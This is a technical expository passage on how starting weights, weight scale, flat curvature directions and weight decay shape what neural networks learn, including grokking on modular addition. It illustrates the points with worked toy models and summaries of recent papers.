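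If the initial function is random with mean zero, the expected squared error splits in the same way, into the error from a zero start plus the average squared error of the reconstruction. The second term can't be negative, so a random start adds error on average. An individual random start can still do better than a zero start. If the true answer for (1, −2) is 1, the start (1, 0) gets it exactly right and a zero start doesn't. Zhang and colleagues note that an initial function that already contains useful information, for example from earlier learning on related tasks, could lower the error.

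Setting all the weights to zero would remove the initial function, but a deep network can't train from that point because the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues instead make two copies of the network with identical starting weights and use their difference, divided by √2, as the output. This antisymmetric initialization makes the initial output zero on every input. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so the combined kernel equals the original.

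In the two-weight model, both copies start at (1, 0). Training moves them in opposite directions along (2, 1), to about (2.41, 0.71) and (−0.41, −0.71). Their difference divided by √2 is (2, 1), the same solution that training reaches from zero. Each copy still has w₁ − 2w₂ = 1, as the invariance requires, but these two values cancel in the output. An earlier trick duplicates only the neurons of the last hidden layer and gives the duplicates opposite outgoing weights. This also makes the initial output zero, but Zhang and colleagues show that it removes the contribution of all earlier layers to the kernel and doubles the rest.

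Their experiments go from very wide networks to a fairly ordinary one:

| Data | Hidden layers | Result with antisymmetric initialization |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points from sin(4x) | 2 of 5,000 neurons | A flatter curve between the points, and faster training |
| 400 Boston house prices, 106 for testing | 1 of 100,000 neurons | Much lower test error, and faster training |
| MNIST, images of handwritten digits | 4 of 400 neurons | Over 90% training and test accuracy after one pass through the data |

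On the first two datasets, the two-part formula also closely predicted the test outputs of the network without the trick. The starting weights were unusually large, with a standard deviation ten times a common default for the sine curve and five times for the house prices, which makes the initial function matter more than usual. The MNIST network used a classification loss and the Adam optimizer, which the theorem doesn't cover. Its advantage was greatest early in training, so some of it may come from faster training rather than a better final solution.

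Zhang and colleagues also trained a network twice from the same starting weights, once to minimize the average squared error and once to minimize the average fourth power of the error. The two trained networks gave nearly the same outputs at 500 test points, although there were only four training points. In the lazy regime, changing the loss changes the path the weights take but not where they end up, as long as both losses are smallest at a perfect fit.

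### When the features change

The proof of invariance assumes that each weight's effect on the output stays the same during training. Adding a second layer breaks this assumption. Let the output be c(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂), with one outer weight c and two inner weights v₁ and v₂. The network still computes a linear function of the input, with effective weights w = cv. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues solve this model exactly in *Get rich quick* (2024) for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

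Training changes v only along the training input (2, 1), so v₁ − 2v₂ stays constant. The prediction for (1, −2) is c(v₁ − 2v₂), so training multiplies it by the ratio of the final c to the initial c. To find the final c, Kunin and colleagues use a second constant, the balance δ = c² − |v|², which stays fixed because c² and |v|² always change at the same rate.

When the null space has one dimension, as here, these constants determine the end point. Let β* be the smallest interpolating solution, and let k be the component of the starting inner weights along the null direction, scaled to length 1. If c starts positive and stays so, the final effective weights lie at a distance z from β* along that direction, where

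z = k √( (k² + δ)/2 + √( ((k² + δ)/2)² + |β*|² ) )

The outer square root is the final value of c.

For the training example (2, 1) with target 5, β* is (2, 1) and |β*|² is 5. Take c = 1 and v = (1, 0), so the effective weights start at (1, 0) as before. Then δ = 0 and k = 1/√5, so k² = 0.2. The inner square root is √(0.01 + 5) ≈ 2.238, the final c is √2.338 ≈ 1.53, and the prediction for (1, −2) rises from 1 to 1.53. Other ways of dividing the same effective weights between the layers give other answers:

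| Initial c | Initial v | Final prediction for (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | (10, 0) | 2.50 |

All three networks compute the same function before training and fit the data perfectly afterward, but knowing the initial function is no longer enough to predict the trained one. When the outer weight c is large, training changes almost only the inner weights, so the result matches the plain linear model. When the inner weights are large, training mostly changes c, so the inner weights nearly keep their original direction and the effective weights end close to (2.5, 0).

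The balance between layers has a different effect in nonlinear networks. In the single linear neuron, a large outer weight keeps training lazy. In a two-layer ReLU network with small starting weights overall, Kunin and colleagues found that larger outer weights made the inner neurons turn quickly toward useful directions. This is the rich, or feature-learning, regime, in which training changes the kernel. When they trained wide networks to imitate a narrow one, these starting weights also gave the lowest test loss.

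### The scale of the starting weights

Scale can decide the outcome even when the initial function is zero. Write each weight of the two-weight model as a difference of squares, w₁ = s₁² − t₁² and w₂ = s₂² − t₂², and start all four stored numbers at α. The initial function is then zero for every α, so antisymmetric initialization would have nothing to remove. Solving gradient flow for the usual training example gives:

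| α | Final weights | Prediction for (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.00, 1.00) | 0.00 |
| 1 | (2.04, 0.92) | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | (2.42, 0.16) | 2.11 |
| 0.01 | (2.49, 0.02) | 2.46 |

The stored numbers grow or shrink at rates proportional to their own size, and those that determine w₁ change twice as fast because the first input is twice as large. If the numbers start large, a tiny relative change is enough to fit the data, so this compounding hardly matters. If they start small, they must grow many times over to fit the data, and by then w₁ is much larger than w₂.

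This is a small diagonal linear network, a standard test case for theories of feature learning. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) shows that gradient flow ends at the interpolating solution that minimizes a certain norm, that smaller α makes this norm favor sparse solutions, which use few of the inputs, and that smaller starts converge more slowly. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) reports that with larger steps, the step size and the path taken also affect the result, though the difference was small in its simulations. A preference for sparse solutions helps if the true rule is sparse, but if the right weights are (2, 1), the large start does better.

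Scale also moves ordinary networks between the two regimes during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes how the same finite network can be lazy or rich depending on a constant that multiplies its output. When the constant is large, small changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, and the features barely change from where they started.

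The difference can show up on inputs left out of training. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained networks on a continuous version of XOR, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two conditions holds, and withheld one region of inputs. Only the networks with small starting weights gave the right answers in that region. They had learned to ignore irrelevant differences between inputs, while the lazy networks had kept essentially random features from their starting weights.

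Reducing the output multiplier can improve test accuracy, but only up to a point. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, trained image classifiers with different output multipliers until all had more than 99% training accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one architecture reached 53.57% test accuracy with the default multiplier of 1 and 59.76% with a multiplier of 1/16, each at its best learning rate. Even smaller multipliers lowered accuracy. On artificial dog pictures, choosing the right multiplier mattered more as the pictures became more complex.

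Yeom and colleagues explain the optimum with a two-layer ReLU network. When the starting weights are very small, the neurons line up with directions set by the particular training sample before the loss falls much, and they can line up too closely. When the weights are large, the network overfits in the usual way. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that intermediate regimes can generalize best, depending on the task. The CIFAR test images are of the same kind as the training images, so the six-point gap doesn't show how much the solutions differ off-distribution, or whether the same multiplier would be best there.

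Small starting weights still affect the trained network, even when they lead to well-learned features. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) predicts, before training, what share of the learned solution each neuron will carry. Over 20 seeds per setting, the prediction error stayed about the same at scales from a quarter of the baseline to five times the baseline. The neurons also lined up very closely, with a median largest angle of 0.003 to 0.037 radians, depending on the scale. Shares can shift between ReLU neurons that point in the same direction without changing the output, so in this case the starting weights affect how the solution is divided among neurons far more than they affect the network's behavior.

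## Nearly flat directions and training that ends before they are learned

In the two-weight model, the training example (2, 1) leaves the direction (1, −2) exactly flat. Suppose the data also contain a tiny second input, (0.001, −0.002), with target 0.005. Only the weights (3, −1) fit both examples, so the data now determine that the prediction for (1, −2) should be 5. But gradient descent from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1 first goes to (2, 1), where the loss, half the sum of the two squared errors, is only 0.0000125. After 100,000 steps, the model still predicts about 0.24 for (1, −2). The curvature is 5 along (2, 1) but only 0.000005 along (1, −2), and training can end long before the weights move far enough along such a flat direction to fit the data.

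### How much of the start survives

Near a minimum, each eigenvector of the Hessian acts like a separate problem with one weight. Let w be the position along the eigenvector, ŵ its value at the minimum, h the curvature and r the learning rate. The slope is h(w − ŵ), so each step subtracts rh(w − ŵ) and multiplies the distance to ŵ by 1 − rh. After T steps, the surviving share of the starting error is

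(1 − rh)^T

With r = 0.1 and T = 100,000, this gives:

| Curvature h | Share of the starting error left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, to more than 4,500 decimal places |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 |

For small rh the share is close to exp(−rhT), so the boundary lies around h = 1/(rT), here 0.0001. Training settles the weights along directions where h is much larger than this and barely moves them where h is much smaller. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) use the matrix version of this formula in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* to study linear regression and kernel methods.

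Weight decay of strength d subtracts a further rdw at each step. The weight then heads for hŵ/(h + d) instead of ŵ, and each step multiplies its distance from that point by 1 − r(h + d). Writing S for (1 − r(h + d))^T and w₀ for the starting value, the final weight is

(1 − S) × hŵ/(h + d) + S × w₀

This is a weighted average of the fitted value ŵ, zero and the starting value. For d = 0.0001, with r and T as before, the shares are:

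| Curvature h | Fitted value | Zero | Starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 9% | 0.002% |
| 0.0001 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 0.000001 | 0.6% | 63% | 36% |

Where a weight ends up depends mainly on which of h, d and 1/(rT) is largest. The weight ends near its fitted value if h is much larger than the other two, near zero if d is, and near its starting value if 1/(rT) is. Here d and 1/(rT) are equal, so weights along the flattest directions end partway between their starting values and zero. Along the direction with h = 0.000001, the weight would keep 90% of its starting value after 10,000 steps, but only 0.004% after a million.

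### Curvatures over many orders of magnitude

Physicists call a model sloppy when successive eigenvalues shrink by a roughly constant factor, so that each tenfold range of curvature contains about the same number of directions. The idea comes from systems biology, where rate constants in detailed models of cells could vary by orders of magnitude with little effect on the fit. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) give the example of a twenty-parameter model of a small neural circuit in crabs, in which the curvatures differ by a factor of about 10¹⁰. Since the effect of a change grows with its square, some combinations of parameters can vary 100,000 times as much as others for the same effect on the circuit's rhythm.

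Bauer and colleagues also measured a trained image classifier, ResNet20, which has about 270,000 weights and classified all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly. It had about ten large curvatures, one per class, followed by a long tail of smaller ones, with about the same number of directions in each factor-of-ten range of curvature. This pattern covered thousands of directions and emerged during training. Their estimate used 1,500 images with ten outputs each, so it could detect at most 15,000 nonzero curvatures and does not show how the remaining directions differ from one another.

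Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, trace much of the pattern to the training inputs. Typical image data vary a lot along a few directions and very little along many others, and the curvatures of trained networks show a similar spread. Networks trained on artificial inputs without this structure lacked the spread and generalized poorly. In a network with about 0.8 million weights, only about 2,500 directions, or 0.3%, had curvature above a threshold based on the number of training examples.

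Measurements of large language models do not yet resolve the flat end of the spectrum. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of an OpenAI model with 120 billion weights, but they could run only ten iterations of a method that finds the extreme eigenvalues first. They also found large negative eigenvalues, so the model was not at a minimum of the loss on the text they used. Along a direction with negative curvature, 1 − rh is greater than 1, and differences between starting weights grow at first instead of fading.

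*Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the curvatures of a math-trained Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights stay below a power-law curve. The calculation covers the singular values of the weight matrices and ignores interactions between layers. When Granziol and Juarev ignored such interactions in a smaller language model, their curvature estimates had an average relative error of 94%. So the power law is suggestive, but it doesn't give reliable values for h in the survival formula.

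### Which nearly flat directions affect behavior

Many nearly flat directions have little effect on behavior anywhere. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, studied a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights trained on CIFAR-10. They first rescaled the images so that the 100 most variable directions had equal variance and the others much less. They then compared the trained network with a copy that had the same weights but no ReLUs, for which the flat directions can be counted exactly:

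| Directions in the copy | Number | Effect on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Steep | 900 | Large on ordinary images |
| Flat because of symmetry | 383,232 | None on any input |
| Flat because of the data | 26,748 | Only through image patterns that hardly vary in the training data |

The ReLUs break most of these symmetries, but only weakly, so the loss curves slightly along the symmetric directions. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 steepest directions of the real network lay almost entirely outside the copy's flat directions, which supports the comparison.

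The 26,748 directions in the last row are the counterpart of (1, −2) in the two-weight model. An unusual image may contain a lot of a pattern that was faint in training, and the network's output then depends on weights that training hardly moved. These directions outnumber the steep ones by about thirty to one, but they make up only 6.5% of all directions. The share of weight space that is nearly flat therefore greatly overstates how much behavior the data leave undetermined.

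### Training without the steepest directions

*Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2025) tested which directions are necessary for training. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small random batch of the data. Earlier work had found that after a few steps of SGD, the gradient lies almost entirely along the few steepest directions of the loss, about one per class. This suggested that learning might happen only along those directions.

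Song and colleagues ran ordinary SGD until the part of the gradient along the steepest directions was, on a running average, more than 95% as long as the full gradient. They then continued training with the full update, with only the part along the steepest directions, or with only the rest, which they call the bulk. They recomputed the steepest directions at every step. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences labeled by sentiment.

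In all three cases, keeping only the part of each update along the steepest directions stopped progress, and the training loss slowly rose in the long run. Removing that part left training as effective as before, although it made up most of each update. Training switched to these modified updates when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so the result isn't limited to the end of training.

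Song and colleagues explain this with the loss ½(1000x² + y²), a valley that is steep along x and gentle along y. At (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along x, but x contributes only 0.05 to the loss while y contributes 0.125. Removing the y part of each update would leave the weights on the valley floor with most of the loss remaining. Random batches keep pushing the weights slightly up the steep walls, so the gradient mostly corrects these small displacements. When they computed each step from all the data instead, the gradient quickly stopped pointing along the steepest directions.

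Later experiments gave similar results. *BSFA* (2025) reports that scaling the bulk part of the updates markedly changed training speed, while scaling the steepest part hardly affected it. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds the same split when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), bulk-only training from the first step often matched ordinary SGD but frequently diverged at larger learning rates. So the steepest directions seem to matter for stability, even though they contribute little to progress.

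In these results, learning happens outside the ten or so steepest directions, but not necessarily in the flattest ones, because the bulk includes every other direction and some of those are still quite steep. Yang and colleagues found that training happens mostly in the "non-sloppy" directions, but they counted thousands of directions above the threshold. The two findings would both hold if most learning took place in directions that rank below the steepest ten but within the steepest few thousand. Song and colleagues also measured effects on the training loss, and they leave the consequences for new inputs to future work.

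The choice of optimizer changes r in the survival formula. Song and colleagues measured how far each optimizer moved the weights relative to the gradient, averaged over the first 1,000 steps of training a transformer. For Adam with momentum and a nominal learning rate of 0.001, this effective rate was 0.0004 in the steepest directions and 2.66 in the bulk. Adam may therefore learn much flatter directions than its nominal learning rate suggests, although the bulk average doesn't give the rate in the very flattest ones.

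### Points where SGD slows or sticks

The survival formula assumes constant curvature. For the loss w⁴/4, the curvature is 3w², which vanishes as w approaches the minimum at zero. Starting from w = 1 with r = 0.1, gradient descent reaches about 0.007 after 100,000 steps, and reaching half that value takes about 400,000 steps in total. A point is called degenerate if the slope there is zero and at least one direction has zero curvature.

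*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* examines such points in models with one or two weights. SGD approached a minimum more slowly the more degenerate it was. In one two-weight model, the perfect solutions formed a line with ordinary curvature across it, and SGD zigzagged along the line to its most degenerate point. In another, where the curvature across the line was also zero, SGD stopped near whatever part of the line it reached first. The Bayesian theory behind the learning coefficient predicts that, with more data, probability concentrates on the most degenerate point in both models, so SGD doesn't always reach the simpler solutions that the theory predicts.

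Batch noise does not reliably erase the starting value along a flat direction, because the random differences between batches shrink together with the curvature. Suppose the correct output is zero plus noise, and the model outputs w₁w₂x. At the weights (0, 1), a noisy batch can push w₁ away from zero, and the loss then pulls w₂ toward zero as well. If the model instead outputs w₁²w₂x, the gradient at (0, 1) is zero for every batch, so neither weight moves.

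The experiments have limited bearing on behavior because every perfect solution in these models computes the same function. SGD moves, or fails to move, only between different ways of storing that function. The experiments also use simple synthetic data, and noise may be only approximately proportional to curvature in large networks.

### What longer training would change

With longer training, the model with the tiny second example approaches the correct prediction of 5 for (1, −2), and the remaining error halves about every 1.4 million steps. But such weak evidence is easily corrupted. If a measurement error raised the second target from 0.005 to 0.006, the prediction would approach 6 instead. Stopping early leaves the model close to its start, which also protects it from fitting this kind of noise.

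With weight decay of 0.0001, the prediction would settle at about 0.24 from any starting weights, and more training would not change it. Runs with different seeds would then give the same wrong prediction, so agreement between seeds after long training may reflect their shared weight decay rather than the data.

Training on a sloppy spectrum also has no natural end point. The boundary between learned and unlearned directions is at a curvature near 1/(rT), so training ten times as long lowers it by a factor of ten. If each factor of ten in curvature contains the same number of directions, the network learns only about the same number of new directions each time training is made ten times longer.

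Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove a related result for networks whose features change during training. They split the initial errors on the training data into components and show that a component along which training has not reduced the loss at all contributes nothing to the change in any other prediction. Such components can hold label noise, which then does no harm on new inputs, but they can also hold real information that the network has not yet learned. The network may become able to learn this information as its features change, which is how Litman and Guo explain grokking, a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. A direction that is nearly flat at one point in training may therefore not stay nearly flat in such a network.

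Mao and colleagues find that, in linear regression, longer training spreads the paths from different random starts over more dimensions. Their measure covers predictions on the training examples over the whole course of training, and those predictions eventually converge, so the wider spread doesn't mean that the finished models differ more. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) finds that architecture and optimizer settings affect a network's predictions less when the inputs are sloppy. But those predictions were for data like the training data, where the faint patterns contribute little.

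Adding different data can change off-distribution behavior much faster than training longer. Adding the example (1, −2) with target 5 to the two-weight model raises the curvature in that direction from 0.000005 to about 5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the error in that direction then halves every step instead of every 1.4 million steps.

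## Modular arithmetic, where weight decay moves a network that already fits its data

Because weight decay also acts along flat directions, it can keep changing a network long after the network fits its training data. Most research on this effect uses modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 11, for example, 9 + 5 = 3. Modulo 59, there are 59², or 3,481, pairs of numbers to add, and a typical experiment trains a network on 40% of them and tests it on the rest.

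The network soon answers all the training sums correctly but gets nearly all the others wrong. It starts to answer the others correctly later, often after thousands more steps. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and named it grokking. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), Wang, Ying and Kanamori trained small transformers on 40% of the sums with a weight decay of 1. The transformers passed 99% test accuracy at step 3,398 on average.

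By then the network represents numbers as points on circles. It adds two numbers by adding their angles, which wrap around as modular sums do, so this method also works for sums it has never seen. A network that has only memorized the training sums fits them equally well. Testing a network on unseen sums shows which solution it has reached, even though those sums come from the same table as the training sums and so are not off-distribution.

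### Fitting first, then sliding

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that small weight decay splits training into two phases. They assume gradient flow on a smooth loss, and that training without decay would converge to a smooth surface of minima, with the curvature across the surface staying above some positive value. If the network can fit its data perfectly, that surface is part of the zero-loss set. For decay of strength d, training then goes as follows:

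1. At times much shorter than 1/d, decay has almost no effect. The weights follow nearly the same path as they would without it and arrive close to the zero-loss set.
2. Near the set, the loss resists any move away from it. This cancels the part of the decay that points off the set, but not the part that points along the flat directions.
3. Over a time of about 1/d, the weights slide along the set in whichever direction reduces their norm (the length of the weight vector) fastest.
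4. The slide slows to a stop where no flat direction reduces the norm any further, to first order.

Suppose the two-weight model has reached (3, −1), where a = 1 and the prediction for (1, −2) is 5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and decay of 0.01, each step multiplies a by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999, so a halves about every 693 steps. After 6,930 steps, the prediction is about 0.005, while the output on the training example stays at about 4.99, just short of the target of 5. With a tenth of the decay, a would take ten times as long to shrink by the same factor, and the weights would stay ten times closer to the line.

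*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves a similar result and illustrates it with linear models that learn addition from one example. A two-weight model trained only on 1 + 1 = 2 starts at (−1, 1), fits the example at about (0, 2), and then moves to about (1, 1), where it adds any two numbers correctly. For a three-weight model trained on 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the solutions form a plane. The model first reaches the plane from each of four starting points, then moves straight toward (1, 1, 1), the point on the plane with the smallest norm.

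Addition happens to be the smallest-norm rule that fits these examples. If the true rule had been to double the second number, decay would have moved the two-weight model away from the correct weights, (0, 2). Boursier and colleagues' theorem does not cover test accuracy either, but smaller weights did help in one of their experiments. They hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 table built from three underlying patterns and trained a model that could use up to ten. Early in training, the model fitted the visible entries with large contributions from many patterns. Decay then shrank all but three of these contributions, and the model filled in the hidden entries correctly.

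### Why the slide can still depend on the start

In a linear model, the zero-loss set is flat and has a single point of smallest norm, so enough weight decay removes the influence of the starting weights. A curved zero-loss set can have several local minima of the norm. Boursier and colleagues show that if decay moves the weights along the set to a strict local minimum, then with small enough decay they stay near it forever, even if a solution with a smaller norm exists elsewhere.

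For example, let the two-weight model store its weights as cubes, w₁ = u³ and w₂ = v³, with decay acting on u and v. The training example (2, 1) with target 5 now requires 2u³ + v³ = 5, which is a smooth curve. On this curve, u² + v² has two local minima. One is at w = (2.5, 0), where u² + v² is about 1.84, and the other is at w = (0, 5), where it is about 2.92. For positive starting values, gradient flow with very small decay goes to the first if v starts below 2u and to the second if v starts above 2u. Two similar starts give these predictions for (1, −2):

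| Start (u, v) | When the model first fits the data | After the slide |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.9) | −6.2 | 2.5 |
| (0.5, 1.1) | −8.2 | −10 |

Here weight decay widens the gap between the two runs from 2 to 12.5. So it can make runs with different seeds agree, as in the linear model, or push them further apart.

### Does this happen in networks that learn to add?

Musat checked the predicted direction in five small two-layer networks trained on sums modulo 11, with seven pairs of numbers held out. At each point in training, he estimated which direction along the zero-loss set would reduce the norm fastest and compared it with the direction the weights were moving. The two matched best during the delayed improvement on the held-out pairs.

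A second experiment, on sums modulo 37, had no fitting phase. At every step, Musat set the second layer to the smallest weights that fit the training sums exactly, so the training loss was zero throughout. The first layer followed a formula he had derived from norm minimization. In five runs trained on 70% of the sums, test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and perfect after about 2,000. The circular representations also appeared. Reducing the norm on the zero-loss set was thus enough to produce grokking in this network.

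Neither theorem covers cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which penalizes a network for giving the correct answer a low probability. It stays above zero even when every answer is correct, because the network could always be more confident. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) used this loss to train networks to add modulo 31, with weight decay and updates whose length does not depend on how small the gradient is. In all 20 runs, between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the networks answered every training sum correctly and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same updates, accuracy on the other sums rose from zero to above 90%, so grokking doesn't require zero loss.

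In these runs, the hidden layer became useful for solving unseen sums before the network's answers to them improved. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a separate output layer to the hidden features, using only the training sums. This output layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen sums more than 3,000 updates before the network did.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain the same delay through the small training error that weight decay leaves. For squared error and a class of networks that includes ReLU networks without bias terms, they prove that this error is proportionally largest in the parts of the target that the current features represent poorly. In a simplified model of training, the error then strengthens the missing features until the network can answer new sums.

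This account may be closer to norm minimization than it looks. In the two-weight model, the leftover error is the gap between 4.99 and 5, and its gradient exactly balances the decay pulling the weights off the line. But the model has fixed features, so it can't show whether leftover error also builds new features.

### The amount of decay

Both accounts predict that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay strength. Pracher and colleagues found this pattern for weak decay in a grid of 84 × 90 networks with different learning rates and decay strengths. They also point out that linear models with fixed features can show the same pattern, so the timing alone doesn't identify the mechanism.

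*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep on sums modulo 97, with ten seeds for each strength of decay:

| Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

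Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1 shortened the time to generalize about sixfold, compared with the tenfold reduction that inverse proportion would give. The failures at 0.01 may only be long delays, since inverse proportion would put generalization beyond step 100,000. The failures at 2 and 5 have a different cause. In Pracher and colleagues' theory, decay above a critical strength stops the useful features from growing large enough, and even stronger decay prevents the network from fitting the training data.

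The critical strength of weight decay depends on the setup. Most runs in this sweep failed with a decay of 2, but Wang and colleagues' transformers reached 99% test accuracy with that decay by step 1,528 on average, in less than half the steps they needed with a decay of 1. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) also describes a lower threshold, below which the circular structure does not form.

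### Decay during only part of training

In the two-weight model, the timing of decay makes no difference. With the learning rate and decay used above, 5,000 steps of decay multiply a by about 0.0067 whether they come early or late. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) reports a transformer task where timing matters a great deal.

The task uses 16 symbols and eight rules, each a fixed random rearrangement of the symbols. Given a symbol and two rules, the network must output the result of applying the first rule and then the second. Training covered 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of rules, and the off-distribution test used the other 19. A network can fit the training data by memorizing each pair separately or by learning the eight rules and combining them.

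Ali trained two-layer transformers for 20,000 steps with three seeds per condition. The initialization scale was 0.8, which means that each weight matrix started with random entries of standard deviation 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of inputs. Decay was on for only 5,000 steps at a time, at four times the strength used for constant decay, so the total amount was equal:

| When decay was on | Average off-distribution accuracy |
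|---|---|
| Never | 0.151 |
| Steps 0 to 5,000 | 0.151 |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.931 |
| Steps 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.735 |
| Throughout, at a quarter of the strength | 0.912 |

Decay in the second quarter of training was enough, and the effect lasted through 10,000 further steps without decay. Ali suggests that at the start neither the memorized answers nor the general method has developed, so decay shrinks the beginnings of both alike, while later it can weaken the memorized answers and let the general method develop. He proves a version of this for a simplified linear model. The theory also predicts that decay near the end of training has no effect, but the result of 0.735 contradicts this.

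Starting the weight decay window at step 100 instead of step 0 raised average accuracy from 0.151 to 0.607, and starting it at step 400 raised it to 0.928. Ali concludes that decay in the first few hundred steps is wasted. However, every window lasted 5,000 steps, so windows that started later also ended later, and the gain might come from the extra decay after step 5,000. Or decay at the higher strength might do harm when it begins at step 0. Comparing windows that start at different steps but end at the same step could separate these explanations.

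The starting weights mattered even when weight decay was well timed. With the initialization scale at 1.1, all 12 runs learned to combine the rules, but at a scale of 0.5, only 8 of 12 scored above 0.5. On modular addition, Ali found that the timing of decay changed how long generalization took but not the outcome. The network generalized at about step 700 with constant decay and at about step 3,500 with decay applied from 10% to 60% of the way through training.

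### Generalizing at a fixed or growing norm

If a small norm were what made networks generalize, preventing the norm from falling should stop them. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this on sums modulo 59. Left alone, their networks reached 90% test accuracy when the norm had fallen to about 54.6, and this value hardly changed with the amount of training data. They then held the norm at a chosen value by rescaling all the weights after every step, with 16 seeds per value:

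| Norm held at | Median step at which test accuracy reached 90% |
|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at every norm, so no particular norm is required, but holding the norm 30% above its usual value made generalization take about seven times as long. At the highest norm, a few runs had still not generalized after 30,000 steps, and an experiment that stopped at 20,000 would have suggested that a high norm prevents generalization. Rescaling the weights once and then letting the norm change freely altered the timing by at most about 15%, because training soon brought the norm back.

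These runs still limit the size of the weights. Whenever a training step would lengthen the weight vector, the rescaling shrinks every weight, much as decay does. The result suggests that networks can generalize without the norm falling, but it leaves open whether they can do so with no limit on their weights. Truong and colleagues also found that the total norm no longer controls when generalization happens in transformers with layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals and so cancels much of the effect of weight size.

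In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained transformers without weight decay on sums modulo 107, and the networks generalized while their norms grew. The networks also learned to imitate the probabilities that a teacher network, already trained to add modulo 113, gave to different answers. The result shows that generalization doesn't require a falling norm. Singh and colleagues take it as a refutation of the norm account, but the teacher supplied information that the training sums alone do not contain. Without a teacher, networks trained on 30% of the sums generalized with weight decay, but those trained without it had not generalized after 15,000 iterations.

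Hwang and Park (2026) make the clearest case that weight decay isn't necessary for generalization, in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*. They trained a two-layer network on 80% of the sums, with no decay and no teacher, and it reached perfect test accuracy. They argue that networks generalize by learning the symmetries of the task, such as a + b = b + a, and that decay mainly tidies the representation afterward. Across 20 runs per task, networks reached perfect accuracy once their violations of these symmetries fell below a threshold. When 80% of the sums are in the training set, about 80% of the unseen sums appear there in reversed order, so a network that learns a + b = b + a can answer most of the test. Symmetry may help less when the network trains on only 30% or 40% of the sums.

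Whether a network keeps changing without weight decay after it fits its data also depends on the loss. With squared error, the gradient vanishes once the fit is perfect, so full-batch gradient descent stops unless something else moves the weights. Boursier and colleagues know of no case of grokking in regression without decay. With cross-entropy, the gradient stays nonzero even after the network classifies every training example correctly. They cite classifiers that generalized late without decay, though decay tends to make the change earlier and sharper.

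Weight decay is not always necessary for generalization, although delayed generalization under squared error seems to need it or some other force along the zero-loss set. It isn't sufficient either. Singh and colleagues' networks, trained on 20% of the sums without a teacher, still had not generalized after 30,000 iterations with decay. Ali's four-layer transformers reached an off-distribution accuracy of only 0.15 with constant decay, compared with about 0.50 with decay in the middle of training. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that learning rules that do not follow the gradient of the loss can hold weight in the flat directions, working against decay. For an ordinary network trained on 30% or 40% of the sums, decay helps a lot and can determine whether the network generalizes within a limited training time.

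## The same data fitted with different optimizers and learning rates

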